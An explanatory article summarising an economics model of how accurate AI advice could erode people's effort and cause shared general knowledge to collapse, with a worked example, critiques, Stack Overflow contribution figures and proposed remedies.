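People who work through a problem may also teach others, for instance by posting the solution online. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens if AI removes people's reason to work through problems.

A good decision in the model needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and specific knowledge, such as how much risk a particular investor can bear. In its simplest version, a person's payoff is:

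payoff = G(X) × G(Y) − cost of effort

X is how precise society's general knowledge is, Y is how precise the person's specific knowledge is, and G turns each into a chance of getting that part right. Her effort improves Y and also adds a little to X. She ignores the addition to X because it mostly benefits other people. AI improves Y for her, so she makes less effort. The stock of general knowledge then changes like this:

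next X = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (X + contribution from everyone's effort)]

Σ² is how quickly changes in the world make old knowledge out of date. Suppose Σ² is 0.1, general knowledge X is 5, and people's effort adds another 5. X then stays at 5 in the next period, because the amount that goes out of date equals the amount added. If AI halves the contribution from effort to 2.5, X falls to about 4.3. Specific knowledge is worth less when there is less general knowledge, so people make even less effort and X falls again.

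Knowledge can collapse if people respond strongly enough to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4%, there is a tipping point below which knowledge falls to zero, and a sufficiently accurate AI makes collapse certain. If effort falls by less than 4%, knowledge settles at a lower but positive level. In both cases, moderately accurate AI may help people, but more accurate AI eventually leaves them worse off.

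The model's conclusions depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge, so even perfect AI recommendations cannot save a society that has lost that knowledge. The second is that AI adds no general knowledge of its own, which is hard to accept now that AI helps scientists design proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the second assumption in an extension, where AI-generated knowledge keeps X from falling to zero but their other main results still hold.

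*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes the same objection about AI's contribution and adds that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to incentives. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. It therefore omits, for example, a retired engineer who teaches an apprentice and might preserve knowledge after the apprentice's incentive to learn has weakened.

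Catrinescu offers some evidence that contributions to shared knowledge are falling. Programmers posted more than 200,000 new questions a month on Stack Overflow at its peak in 2014, and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before chatbots, and a programmer who gets a private answer from AI may still learn from it. But other programmers cannot read that answer, and companies that train models on such sites have less new material.

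The MIT Stone Center, which published Acemoglu and colleagues' model, describes a remedy that would temporarily halt the use of AI agents while public knowledge recovers, then permanently cap their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible and recommends better ways of pooling knowledge that people have checked. The model supports that alternative, because better pooling always makes people better off in it, while a cap would deny them some accurate advice.
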